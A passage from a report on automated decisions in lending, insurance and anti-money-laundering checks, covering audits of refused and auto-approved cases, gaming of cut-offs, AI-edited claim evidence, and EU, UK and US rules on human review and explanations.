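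Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to 372,346 personal-loan applications at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third of the applications led to a loan, and 2.0 per cent of those loans defaulted within five months. Without any assumption about how many of the other applications would have ended in default, the default rate across all applications could have been anywhere from about 0.7 to 67 per cent.

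If there were no hidden differences, the tested credit score would have a 63.7 per cent chance of ranking a defaulter as riskier than someone who repaid. With k at 1.5, that chance could be anywhere from 57.5 to 70.5 per cent. If the bank lent only to the safest third of applicants, switching from an ordinary score to one that allows for hidden differences, with k at 2, would change the decision on 10.1 per cent of applications.

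The records cannot show whether k is right. In the Australian analysis, the researchers also assumed that applicants without a loan were never safer than similar borrowers. But some of those applicants had turned down the bank's offer, perhaps because a competitor offered them a better one, and they may well have been safer.

A lender can replace some of this guesswork with data. Rambachan and colleagues show how to calculate ranges from differences between randomly assigned reviewers, or from a related outcome such as default on a credit card. Using card defaults this way assumes that they are as informative about refused applicants as about approved ones.

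### Approving some refused applicants at random

A lender can find out most directly whether refused applicants would repay by lending to a few of them at random. In this report's lending example, a repaid loan earns $600, a default loses $6,000, and the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 17.0 per cent. Suppose it randomly approves 300 applicants whose predicted risk is 20 per cent.

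If the prediction is right, about 60 of the 300 borrowers will default and the lender will lose $216,000. If their true risk is only 10 per cent, the test will cost about $18,000, and the lender will learn that it should have referred these applicants to an underwriter, which would have been worth $206 per applicant. A lender that refuses 5,000 such applicants a year would be giving up about $1 million annually. The test is therefore expensive mainly when the model is right. With 300 loans, the lender can estimate the default rate to within about 4.5 percentage points.

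The lender can reduce the cost by making smaller loans, although people may repay a small loan more reliably than a large one. It can also concentrate on applicants just beyond the refusal cut-off, where the expected loss is lowest and a change in the cut-off is most plausible. Software has to choose the applicants, because underwriters would tend to pick the promising ones. The lender should record each applicant's chance of selection. If it approves 5 per cent of people just beyond the cut-off and 1 per cent of those further away, each loan represents 20 applicants in the first group and 100 in the second.

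The FDIC objects that such tests cost too much merely to improve a model. This objection is strongest for large loans such as mortgages, where a few defaults could cost more than the lender would ever gain from a better cut-off. In such markets, loans that underwriters approve below the cut-off can provide some evidence, but those borrowers are not a random sample.

Random approval can also hurt borrowers. At a 20 per cent risk of default, one in five borrowers will default and may face debt collection and a damaged credit record. The other four get a loan they would otherwise have been refused, and future applicants like them may benefit from a better cut-off. A lender can limit the harm by excluding anyone who plainly cannot afford the payments and by not pursuing borrowers in the test for the full debt. Refusing good applicants at random would be harder to defend, and the lender would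 learn nothing because it would not see whether they would have repaid.

A lottery and a fixed cut-off both treat similar people differently. Under the cut-off, an applicant with a predicted risk of 16.9 per cent gets a review and one with 17.1 per cent does not, although the model is not accurate enough to distinguish reliably between them.

Leitão and colleagues note that payment-fraud analysts mainly see the purchases the model is least confident about, so their decisions are a poor guide to the rest. A card issuer could learn more by approving a few purchases it would normally decline, if it refunds any customer who loses money. But a bank should not release a suspected scam transfer as an experiment when the customer might lose their savings.

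### Auditing paid claims and closed alerts

Automatically paid claims and closed alerts are easier to check than declined loan applications, because the institution can reopen the file without having to risk making a loan or guess what would have happened.

The audit should begin with a full list of the cases that software settled, including any alerts it suppressed before an analyst could see them. Software then draws a random sample, and staff must not replace a difficult file with an easier one. Before the review starts, the institution should define a missed case, such as an alert that should have led to a suspicious activity report, or a claim overpaid by more than $100.

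An experienced reviewer then decides each case without seeing the score or the original decision. In Jesus and colleagues' fraud experiment, seeing a score made analysts less accurate, which is one reason to hide it. The institution should mix the audit files with ordinary referrals, because a reviewer who receives them all together will know that software passed every one. A second reviewer should examine any apparent mistake, again without knowing the earlier answers. When missed cases are rare, the first reviewer's false alarms could outnumber them. If 1 per cent of sound closures look suspicious to that reviewer, a sample of 300 will produce about three false alarms.

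The number of files depends on how low an error rate the institution wants to establish. If the true rate of missed cases is p, the chance that a sample of n files contains none is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 1 per cent and n at 300, that chance is about 5 per cent, which is why Deng's method needs about 300 clean cases to establish a rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A bank that closed 100,000 alerts and finds no missed cases in a sample of 300 may still have missed up to 1,000. Dividing 3 by the number of clean files gives the approximate upper limit on the rate, so establishing a rate below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 files.

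| Files sampled | Missed cases found | 95% upper bound | Possible missed cases in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | 1,600 |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% | 2,600 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.26% | 260 |

The sample size needed hardly depends on the total number of cases, so a sample of 300 files works about as well for a million closures as for 10,000. At 25 minutes each, reviewing 300 files takes 125 hours, and reviewing 3,000 takes 1,250. A small bank could spread the 300 over a year, at 25 a month. But finding no missed cases in one month's 25 files would only rule out error rates above about 11 per cent, so the bank could be slow to notice that its software had deteriorated.

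These bounds assume that the reviewers recognise every missed case. If they catch only 60 per cent and find none in 300 files, the upper bound rises from 1.0 to about 1.7 per cent. The bank can estimate the catch rate by including files with known errors. But the audit will not detect a new laundering method that nobody at the bank recognises.

### Sampling more heavily near the cut-off

Missed cases are usually more common just below an alert cut-off than far below it. A stratified sample divides the cases into groups and takes a chosen number from each.

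Suppose a bank closed 100,000 alerts, of which 10,000 scored just below the cut-off. Of those 10,000, 4 per cent were missed cases, as were 0.1 per cent of the other 90,000, making 490 in total. The bank does not yet know these figures. A simple random sample of 600 would include only about 60 alerts from near the cut-off and find about three missed cases in total. If the bank instead sampled 300 alerts from each group, it would find about 12 missed cases near the cut-off and probably none or one in the rest. Its estimate of total missed cases would be about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 1,200.

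The bank has to scale up each group separately. Twelve missed cases among the 300 sampled alerts near the cut-off represent about 400 among all 10,000 such alerts. Dividing 12 by the full sample of 600 would give a rate of 2 per cent, four times the true figure. U.S. Bank's below-threshold tests were similarly a poor guide to alerts far from the threshold.

If the bank sampled only alerts near the cut-off, it would learn whether to move the cut-off but would leave out 90 of the 490 missed cases. Even if the bank finds no missed cases in a sample of 300 low-scoring alerts, the whole low-scoring group could still contain up to about 900, so the bank may need to sample more of it.

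Insurers can group claims by the amount paid as well as by the score. If 1 per cent of claims account for a fifth of the money, a simple random sample of 300 would contain only about three of them. The insurer could instead review 100 large claims and 200 smaller ones, then report the share of claims it paid wrongly and the share of money it overpaid.

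## Applicants and fraudsters who learn the cut-offs

An audit may find few bad claims below an insurer's limit for automatic payment, but that can change once people learn the limit. Some cut-offs are public, such as the amounts in the EU's payment exemption or the $10,000 threshold for US cash reports. People can discover others by trial and error. If a lender refuses an applicant at one stated income and accepts them at a slightly higher one, the applicant knows roughly where the cut-off is. Criminals with stolen card numbers make tiny purchases to see which cards still work. A bank may notice this as a run of small payments to one shop from unrelated customers. Employees may see the cut-off on their screens.

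### How bunching shows in the data

When people aim for a cut-off, cases pile up on the favourable side. Suppose an insurer automatically pays claims under $2,500 and counts a month's claims in bands of $100. It can use the trend in the bands further from the cut-off to estimate how many claims would fall near $2,500 if nobody were aiming for it.

| Claim amount | Expected claims | Actual claims |
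|---|---|---|
| $2,200–2,299 | 220 | 220 |
| $2,300–2,399 | 210 | 210 |
| $2,400–2,499 | 200 | 350 |
| $2,500–2,599 | 190 | 120 |
| $2,600–2,699 | 180 | 180 |

There are 150 extra claims just below the limit and 70 missing just above it. Seventy of the extra claims may come from customers who claimed slightly less than their loss to avoid a review, which costs the insurer nothing. The other 80 are probably inflated smaller claims or claims for losses that never happened.

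Bunching can also have innocent causes. Shops often set prices such as $2,499, and Freddie Mac's software tells lenders which changes would bring a mortgage closer to acceptance. The insurer can test for gaming by moving the limit to $2,200. If the bunching moves too, people are responding to the limit. The insurer should also review a random sample of claims from the crowded band, because the counts don't show which 80 claims are bad.

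Borrowers may aim for a round number even if they don't know the lender's rule. In *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance* (2015), Mark Garmaise found that unusually many US mortgage applicants reported personal assets just above round numbers. Those applicants were almost 25 percentage points more likely to fall behind on payments, compared with an average rate of 20 per cent. The difference exceeded 40 points where the lender had not verified the assets. A lender could therefore ask for a bank statement when an unverified figure is just above a round number.

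### Loan officers who try again

A lender that removes its staff's discretion and bases decisions only on recorded facts may still be open to manipulation. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, examined almost a quarter of a million retail loan applications at a bank that did this. Software calculated each rating from facts such as income, but loan officers entered those facts, and their pay depended on how much they lent.

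The officers often entered an application several times, changing the information until it passed. An earlier version of the study by Berg and colleagues reports that officers did this more for applications near the cut-off, and that their behaviour changed when the bank moved the cut-off. Loans that took more attempts were more likely to default, which suggests that officers were often making applicants look safer than they were, although some changes may have corrected honest mistakes.

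A bank that stores only the final version of each application cannot see what changed between attempts. If it keeps every version, it can refer files whose income rose or debts fell between attempts to someone who earns nothing from the loan. It can also include the number of attempts in its risk model, although loan officers may then test figures on paper first to keep that number low.

Changing how staff are paid may help more. *Do Loan Officers’ Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) examines a lender that switched loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. Loan originations rose by 31 per cent, loan sizes by 15 per cent and default rates by 28 per cent. If the defaulted loans grew in size as much as the rest, the amount in default almost doubled.

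### Defaults on either side of 620

A cut-off can also change how carefully a lender checks an application. Before the 2008 financial crisis, US lenders found it easier to sell subprime mortgages to investors if the borrower had a credit score of at least 620. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) compared loans just above and just below that score. Those just above it defaulted about 10 to 25 per cent more often, although they should have been slightly safer. The researchers concluded that lenders had screened these borrowers less carefully because they expected to pass the risk on to investors.

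Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, argue instead that lenders adopted the 620 cut-off in response to Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's underwriting guidelines, and used it to decide which applicants to screen more closely. Defaults would then jump at 620 even if selling loans had no effect on lenders' care. In support of this view, lenders that sold few of their loans used the cut-off at least as much as other lenders did. Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, later provided further evidence that loan sales weakened screening, but specifically for subprime loans with little documentation.

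Both explanations mean that a jump in defaults is poor evidence that borrowers are gaming the system. In the earlier lending example, about 2.7 per cent of automatically approved loans right at the approval cut-off will default, compared with 1.2 per cent of loans that an underwriter approves for equally risky applicants, even if nobody cheats. A cluster of applications on one side of the cut-off is a better warning sign, because a review cannot change how many people applied with a given score.

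### Edited photographs and invented documents

People can fabricate the evidence for an insurance claim as well as the amount. Allianz UK (2026) describes a claim of about £1,000 for a van's cracked bumper. The photograph was identical to one on the owner's business page, except that a fraudster had added the crack with AI. In another case, a customer claimed £80,000 for a flooded kitchen, but the ripples in the image looked wrong and the reflections did not match the cupboards. Admiral's *The White Lie Effect* describes a car owner who changed the number plate in a photograph to claim for the same damage twice. Aviva (2026) reports a growing number of claims with AI-generated images, particularly in motor insurance.

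The available counts give much less evidence of how common this is. They include insurers' own totals, an industry count in Finance Norway's *Insurance fraud in Norway*, figures from AXA España's *XIII Mapa AXA del Fraude en España* (2026), and a survey by Verisk (2026), which sells fraud-detection software.

| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aviva | Suspect claims at its own brands, 2025 | More than 18,400, worth £233 million |
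| Admiral | Value of fraudulent claims it detected, 2025 | £86.8 million, up 71% |
| Allianz UK | Its own fraud cases of all kinds, 2025 | More than 34,200, worth nearly £174 million |
| AXA España | Its own confirmed frauds, 2025 | Almost 24,000 |
| Finance Norway | Claims that member insurers rejected as fraud, 2025 | 1,744, down from 1,752 |
| Verisk | Answers from 300 US claims managers, winter 2025–26 | 99% had met manipulated or AI-altered documents |

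None of the insurers counts AI-edited evidence separately. Admiral links its increase to customers exaggerating and to its own better detection. Aviva's total includes Direct Line for the first time, so it can't be compared with earlier years. Verisk's 99 per cent doesn't measure how often managers see altered evidence, because a manager who has seen one altered receipt is counted the same as one who sees ten a day.

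The Norwegian figures come closest to counting false documents separately. False documents made up 0.9 per cent of 563 motor frauds, or about five cases, compared with 0.2 per cent in 2024. But a collision claim with a doctored photograph may appear under collisions instead, and no count includes fakes that nobody detected. Two-thirds of the managers in Verisk's survey believed that digital fraud often or very often goes undetected.

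Large percentage increases should be read with similar care. Auto Express described an earlier Allianz finding both as a trebling of cases involving doctored images and as a rise of up to 300 per cent, which would be a quadrupling. Neither figure shows how large the problem was without the starting number of cases.

### When customers send AI agents

Customers' own AI agents can now make repeated attempts with little effort. PYMNTS's *Insurers Let AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms* (2026) reports that two US insurance marketplaces, The Zebra and Insurify, let personal agents compare quotes. Another company, Buddy, lets agents buy a policy in an early version of its service, and Lemonade is preparing to support them. Insurance Business's *AI agents are already calling insurers, warns Guardian Life tech chief* (2026) reports that agents are also phoning insurers. Dina's *Guardian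 hands 1 million dental calls a year to Sierra's AI agents* (2026) reports that Guardian Life plans to use AI agents for about a million dental benefit calls a year. Some of these calls may soon be between two AI agents.

Suppose 10,000 customers each ask an insurer for three quotes, for a total of 30,000. If a fifth of them switch to agents that ask for 40 quotes each, the total rises to 104,000 with no more customers or fraudsters than before. An insurer that treats many quote requests from one customer as a sign of probing would then flag 2,000 people who are only comparing prices.

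An insurer trying to spot manipulated quote requests should look at what changes between them. An honest agent may try different deductibles or amounts of cover, because the customer can choose those. The customer's address, annual mileage and past claims are facts, so they should stay the same unless someone is correcting an error.

A small error rate is also more dangerous when fraudsters can submit many claims. If software passes 2 per cent of fabricated claims, a fraudster who submits a single claim will probably fail. If a fraudster submits 50 and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. Real attempts are often similar, so they may all pass or all fail for the same reason.

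### Models that expect people to respond

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules that take people's responses into account. Computer scientists including Moritz Hardt named the field in a 2016 paper. A strategic model accounts for what applicants would change to pass the lender's rule once it is announced, whereas an ordinary model is built on the assumption that they will look the same.

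Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone with a true score of 700 or more. Applicants can raise their apparent score without becoming any safer, but each point costs them $10 in money or effort, and a loan is worth $300 to them. If the cut-off is 700, everyone with a true score above 670 will find it worth reaching. The lender can respond by raising the cut-off to 730, which only people with a true score of at least 700 will find worth reaching.

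With the stricter cut-off, the lender approves the right people, but an applicant with a true score of 715 has to spend $150 on inflating her score to be approved. If she doesn't know how, or refuses to, the lender rejects her although she is a good risk. The stricter cut-off therefore puts honest applicants at a disadvantage, and it works only if gaming costs everyone about the same.

Some ways of reaching a cut-off make the applicant a safer borrower. Paying off a credit card raises a score and also leaves more income to repay the new loan, while overstating income raises only the score. A lender that treats every rise as gaming would discourage people from reducing their debts. To distinguish real improvement from gaming, a lender can compare borrowers who recently moved from 690 to 705 with those who have been at 705 for years. Suppose the usual default rates are 6 per cent at 690 and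 4 per cent at 705. If the recent movers default at 4 per cent, their improvement was probably real. If they default at 6 per cent, their risk did not fall when their score rose.

### What the defences cost

A limit on repeat applications slows probing, but it also stops people who mistyped their income from correcting it. A firm can instead keep every version of an application and refer suspicious changes to reviewers, which is less harsh but takes reviewers' time.

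Checking for links between applications helps to detect a fraudster who uses many names. A lender can look for shared phones, devices or bank accounts, and an insurer can look for the same photograph in two claims. Families and flatmates also share phones, devices and accounts, so a link should lead to a review rather than a refusal. Norwegian insurers share a register of reported claims, and another that includes rejected applications for life and health-related cover. Insurers may use the first only when registering claims, and the second contains no health information. These restrictions limit the intrusion, but also what insurers can find. In Verisk's survey, only 27 per cent of managers thought US insurers shared data on suspicious images effectively.

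Randomly reviewing some cases that would otherwise pass leaves no amount completely safe for a fraudster. If an insurer reviews 5 per cent of small claims at $40 per review, it spends an average of $2 per small claim. If adjusters catch 60 per cent of the invalid claims they review, someone who exaggerates one claim has a 3 per cent chance of being caught, which may not deter many people. A ring that submits 50 invalid claims has a 78 per cent chance of having at least one caught, and if the insurer can link the claims, one discovery may expose the rest.

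An insurer can also vary its cut-off at random. If it draws a new limit between $2,000 and $2,500 for each claim, a claim of $2,450 has only a 10 per cent chance of automatic payment. But for every 1,000 honest claims spread evenly over that range, about 500 will need a review, at a total cost of $20,000. Fraudsters who learn the range can still claim just under $2,000, so the method only reduces what they take. Random variation is easier to justify in choosing which claims to review than in deciding who gets a loan.

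Image checks look for signs of editing or for a reliable record of the photograph's origin. Some cameras and apps attach a digital signature that shows whether anyone has changed the file since. GDV, the German insurers' association, notes that doctored evidence often contains many small inconsistencies. Gaweda, van Es and colleagues (2025), writing for the actuarial firm Milliman, warn that even trained experts struggle to recognise manipulated images. In Verisk's survey, 32 per cent of managers were very confident of identifying deepfakes, compared with 58 per cent for edits to real photographs or videos.

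Suppose 100 of 10,000 claims include a fabricated photograph, and a tool detects 80 of them but also flags 3 per cent of the honest claims. It flags 377 claims, of which 297 are honest. Many customers also edit photographs for harmless reasons. In Verisk's consumer survey, 52 per cent thought it acceptable to adjust brightness or contrast to make damage easier to see, while 13 per cent thought it acceptable to create a picture of damage that never occurred. *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports an investigator's concern that genuine footage is being dismissed as AI-generated, the opposite of the mistake insurers usually fear.

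An insurer should respond to a flagged photo by asking for the original file or inspecting the car. A missing digital signature is weak evidence of fraud, because many phones and messaging apps don't preserve one. A genuine photo with a valid signature can still show old damage or a staged accident.

Such checks can affect many people. AXA's Spanish business investigated just under 65,000 suspicious claims in 2025 and confirmed fraud in almost 24,000, so about 41,000 investigations ended without a finding of fraud. That was an improvement on 2021, when it investigated more than 74,000 claims and found no more fraud than in 2025. AXA España's *XII Mapa AXA del Fraude en España* (2025) reports that the company received 25,000 to 30,000 claims documents a day and used AI to check the authenticity of only 500, with plans to reach 6,000 by the end of that year.

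Delaying payment gives an insurer time to notice that several claims use the same photograph. If 1 per cent of claims are fraudulent, though, a delay on every claim makes 99 honest customers wait for each fraudster. The insurer could delay only claims on new policies or those with recently changed bank details, where a wait is more likely to be useful.

### Secrecy and explanation

Lenders and insurers have a reason to hide their cut-offs, but they often have a legal duty to explain their decisions. A useful explanation doesn't always require an exact number, so they can sometimes do both. A lender can tell an applicant that her debts are too high for her income without saying that the limit is 45 per cent. Knowing the limit would help her more, since at 46 per cent she would see that she needs to pay off only a little, but it would also help someone else overstate his income by just enough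 to qualify.

The harm from applicants knowing the limit depends on whether the lender checks their income. If the lender compares the stated figure with tax records, an applicant who knows the limit can do little except reduce the debt. If it accepts whatever people type, keeping the limit secret protects it only until someone has tried a few times. The loan officers studied by Berg and colleagues got applications through without a published limit. Paying for verification is therefore usually better than relying on secrecy, at least for facts that applicants can legitimately change.

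The case for secrecy is stronger for the signals that reveal fraud. An insurer that explains which flaw exposed a fake photograph helps the next fraudster avoid it, without helping honest customers improve. But an honest customer still needs to know that the insurer doubts her photograph, so that she can send the original or ask for an inspection. The insurer can tell her this without describing its detection method.

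The risk that applicants and fraudsters will learn the cut-offs doesn't justify hiding them from a supervisor, as U.S. Bank did with its alert caps. A supervisor needs the exact cut-offs, their past values and the number of cases on either side to see whether customers or staff are gaming them.

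## The rights of people subject to automated decisions

An applicant refused by a lender can often demand the reasons, though the lender may keep its exact cut-offs secret. In the EU and Britain, someone refused by software alone can usually also ask for a person to reconsider the decision. A firm can avoid some of these duties if a person makes the decision, so whether they apply depends largely on how much that person must do for the decision to count as human.

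### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The leading ruling on it is the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit bureau involved. The court treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so a firm can break it even if no customer objects.

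The GDPR does not define "decision". The court reads the word broadly enough to include calculating a credit score, and the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

A firm's decision still counts as "solely" automated if an employee only clicks a button to approve it. The EU regulators' guidelines, which Zwenne (2022) quotes in a Leiden University presentation, require more than symbolic human involvement. If a person reviews the case and considers other factors before deciding, the decision is not solely automated. Under the guidelines, that person should also have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

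Refusing someone a loan has a significant effect on them. For less obvious cases, the law firm Baker McKenzie lists signs that an effect is significant, such as a prolonged or permanent impact, or that the person is excluded from something.

A firm may still automate such a decision when this is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. A lender with 50,000 online applications a day can plausibly argue that automation is necessary, but one with 20 a day would find that harder. If a firm relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. According to the preamble, a law may authorise automated decisions for fraud monitoring. Automated decisions can use health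 data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, which further restricts life and health insurers.

Article 22 may change. The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would stop treating it as a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the digital rights group EDRi (2026). EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that the member states' first compromise draft dropped that change. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, but Parliament had not yet settled its own, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

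### When a credit score is itself the decision

In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit bureau, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

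The Court of Justice held that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, if a lender "draws strongly" on that score. Without this rule, neither company might have to explain a refusal properly, because the bureau could say it had decided nothing and the lender could not describe a calculation it had never seen.

The Court of Justice's ruling depends on how lenders use the score. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, and Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court of Justice relied on that description. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in this case and whether an exception applied.

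Suppose one lender refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low SCHUFA score, while another has underwriters read the files and approves 30 of every 100. The score probably counts as a decision when the first lender uses it, but perhaps not when the second does. A bureau therefore needs to know how its clients use its scores. Because a bureau normally has no contract with the applicant, the German court looked for a national law that would permit the scoring. The court had serious doubts about the German law, which regulates how firms use scores but not how bureaus produce them.

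### What a firm has to explain

The facts of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice, 2025) show why an explanation may need checking. A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her creditworthiness too low. But the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

The court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. She must be able to understand which of her data the software used and how, so that she can contest the decision. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because most people could not follow either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

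For example, a lender could write: "We refused your application because you missed two payments in the past year. With no missed payments, we would have approved it." This is more useful than a list of 200 variables. But this approach can reveal a cut-off if the lender says that an extra €150 of monthly income would have been enough. The court suggested the method but did not require it, so a lender could describe the effect less precisely.

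A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The EU Court of Justice rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

### Worse prices, delays and reviewers who always agree

Suppose software approves a €10,000 loan over five years at 15 per cent interest, when a slightly better score would have meant 9 per cent. The borrower pays about €1,800 more. The GDPR sets no minimum amount for a significant effect, but this difference could well qualify, while an extra half a percentage point, costing about €150, probably would not. An approved borrower is unlikely to contest the price without knowing that a lower one was available, so a lender should explain large differences in price as well as refusals.

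A referral is harder to classify because software routes the case but a person makes the final decision. A day's wait for a credit card is unlikely to count as a significant effect, but a wait of several weeks might if it causes someone to lose a house.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), by its French counterpart, CNIL. Uber said it would appeal, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber's software had suspended drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, without any human involvement. Even temporary suspensions had a significant effect because the drivers could not earn money. A bank that automatically freezes an account for a week could face the same argument, even if an analyst eventually reviews the alert.

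Uber had also lost an earlier case in which it did claim human involvement. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's human reviews were only "a symbolic act", according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Cigna's doctors reportedly took about a second to give each signature, and those signatures would presumably fail the same test.

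A reviewer can agree with the software nearly every time and still pass the test, since the software may nearly always be right. An independent audit of the refusals, like the one suggested earlier for health insurers, would help a firm show that the software is right that often.

Even a careful reviewer may not remove all legal doubt. If low scores still lead to refusal in almost all cases, an applicant could rely on SCHUFA to argue that the score determined the result. *When is a decision automated?*, an article mainly about migration and asylum, argues that current legal definitions fit poorly when software assists a person instead of replacing one. The same problem arises in underwriting. A lender is in a stronger position if its records show what the underwriter examined beyond the score and that this sometimes changed the outcome.

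### Human intervention in money-laundering checks

The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, number 2024/1624, has its own rule on human involvement. Under Article 76(5), as published on EUR-Lex, banks and other covered firms may automate decisions if they use only data obtained through their customer checks. They need "meaningful human intervention" when they decide

- whether to start, refuse or continue a relationship with a customer,
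- whether to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, or
- whether to increase or reduce the checks on a customer.

Under the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, customers may obtain an explanation of an automated decision and challenge it, unless the decision concerns a report of suspicious activity. Explaining such a report could warn a criminal. The regulation applies to most firms from 10 July 2027 and to football clubs and agents from July 2029.

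Unlike Article 22, this rule covers accepting a customer as well as refusing one. A digital bank that opens 10,000 accounts a day would need about 45 reviewers if a person had to spend two minutes on each. The bank would take a risk if it had people only supervise the process and examine doubtful cases, because the text applies to "any decision" on the list and does not define meaningful intervention.

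Closing an alert is not on the list, so a bank could let software close alerts without breaking this rule, unless the closure also changed the level of checks on the customer. The regulation's record-keeping rules do make some wrong closures easier to find later. A firm that assesses suspicious activity must record what it considered and concluded, even if it files no report, and must normally keep that record for five years after the customer relationship ends. US supervisors, by contrast, no longer expect banks to document a decision not to file.

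### Britain's 2025 reform

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. The new articles took effect in February 2026. They define a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". A firm judging whether its process includes such involvement must consider how far the process relies on profiling.

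A British lender can now usually rely on its legitimate business interests to justify an automated refusal, as it can for other uses of personal data, and no longer needs to fit the refusal into one of the EU's exceptions. It must still tell the applicant about the decision, let them comment on and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for health data and other sensitive information, so the reform helps a card issuer more than a life insurer.

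### Reasons for refusal in the US

Under US federal law, a refused borrower has a right to reasons but no general right to a human decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B normally give a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision, so a backlog of referrals can put the lender in breach. The lender must give specific reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to request them, and it cannot simply say that the applicant's score was too low.

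The official commentary on Regulation B describes a way to find the reasons in a scorecard. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the cut-off.

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average near the cut-off | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Existing debts | 30 | 35 | 5 |

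In this invented example, payment history is the main reason, followed by a short credit history. If an application falls in a grey band and an underwriter then refuses it, the commentary also requires the lender to draw its reasons from both the score and the underwriter's assessment. The lender cannot do this if the underwriter records only "declined".

The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds duties when a firm uses a credit report. The firm must tell a refused applicant the name of the credit bureau, any score used and the main factors that lowered it. The applicant can also get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. A borrower who gets much worse terms than others because of a credit report generally receives a notice, which partly addresses the problem of the hidden higher price. In insurance, a higher premium based on a credit report can itself trigger a notice.

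In circulars from 2022 and 2023, the CFPB warned that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons, and that a lender cannot just tick the closest reason on a sample form. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so lenders should check a circular's status before citing it. But the Act and Regulation B still require specific reasons, and the CFPB's 2026 rule on disparate impact did not remove that requirement.

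### California's rules

California's privacy regulator has gone further than federal law. Its regulations took effect in January 2026, and firms already using automated decision-making have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about lending, housing and jobs, but they don't cover insurance.

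The regulations define human involvement more precisely than the GDPR. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Without such a reviewer, the firm must give notice before using the technology, explain its use on request, and generally let people opt out. The firm does not have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to someone with the power to overturn the decision.

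Many bank customers will not benefit from California's privacy law, because it exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which includes most data about household borrowers. A sole trader seeking a business loan may have more protection, since the federal act covers only products for personal or household use.

### From the first notice to the final record

Suppose an EU lender's software refuses a loan to Maria, whose income fell while she was on parental leave. The lender should already have told her on the application form that software might make the decision, what kinds of data it would use and what the consequences could be. When it refuses her, the lender should give the actual reason, such as her income over the past six months, and explain how to reach a person.

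If the applicant asks for a review of her refusal, the lender should send the request to someone who can read the whole file, consider her employer's letter confirming her return to work, and approve the loan at the normal price. A reviewer who can only check that the software followed its rules would have to refuse her again, since the software made no technical mistake. The lender should also avoid judging reviewers by how rarely they reverse a refusal.

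The record should include the data and software version used, the score, the reasons sent to Maria, what the reviewer examined, and the final decision with its date. Without the original data, the lender may be unable to explain the refusal months later, especially if it has since changed the model. The EU AI Act adds separate duties for some credit and insurance systems.

### How often people contest decisions

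There appear to be no published figures on how often people contest automated lending decisions under Article 22, or how often they succeed. The closest figure in the cases above is Cigna's internal estimate that 5 per cent of patients would appeal against one type of refusal, but the estimate concerns medical bills in a different legal system.

A lender can count the challenges it receives but, as with Cigna's appeals, it cannot tell from them how many refusals were wrong. Suppose it refuses 10,000 people, 200 ask for a review, and reviewers reverse 80 of those refusals. The 40 per cent success rate probably overstates the error rate across all refusals, because people with strong cases are more likely to complain. If reviewers then examine a random 300 of the other 9,800 files and find that 15 deserved approval, about 490 of the people who never complained were wrongly refused. The right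 to contest would then have corrected only 80 of about 570 mistakes, or 14 per cent.

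## What bank and insurance supervisors expect

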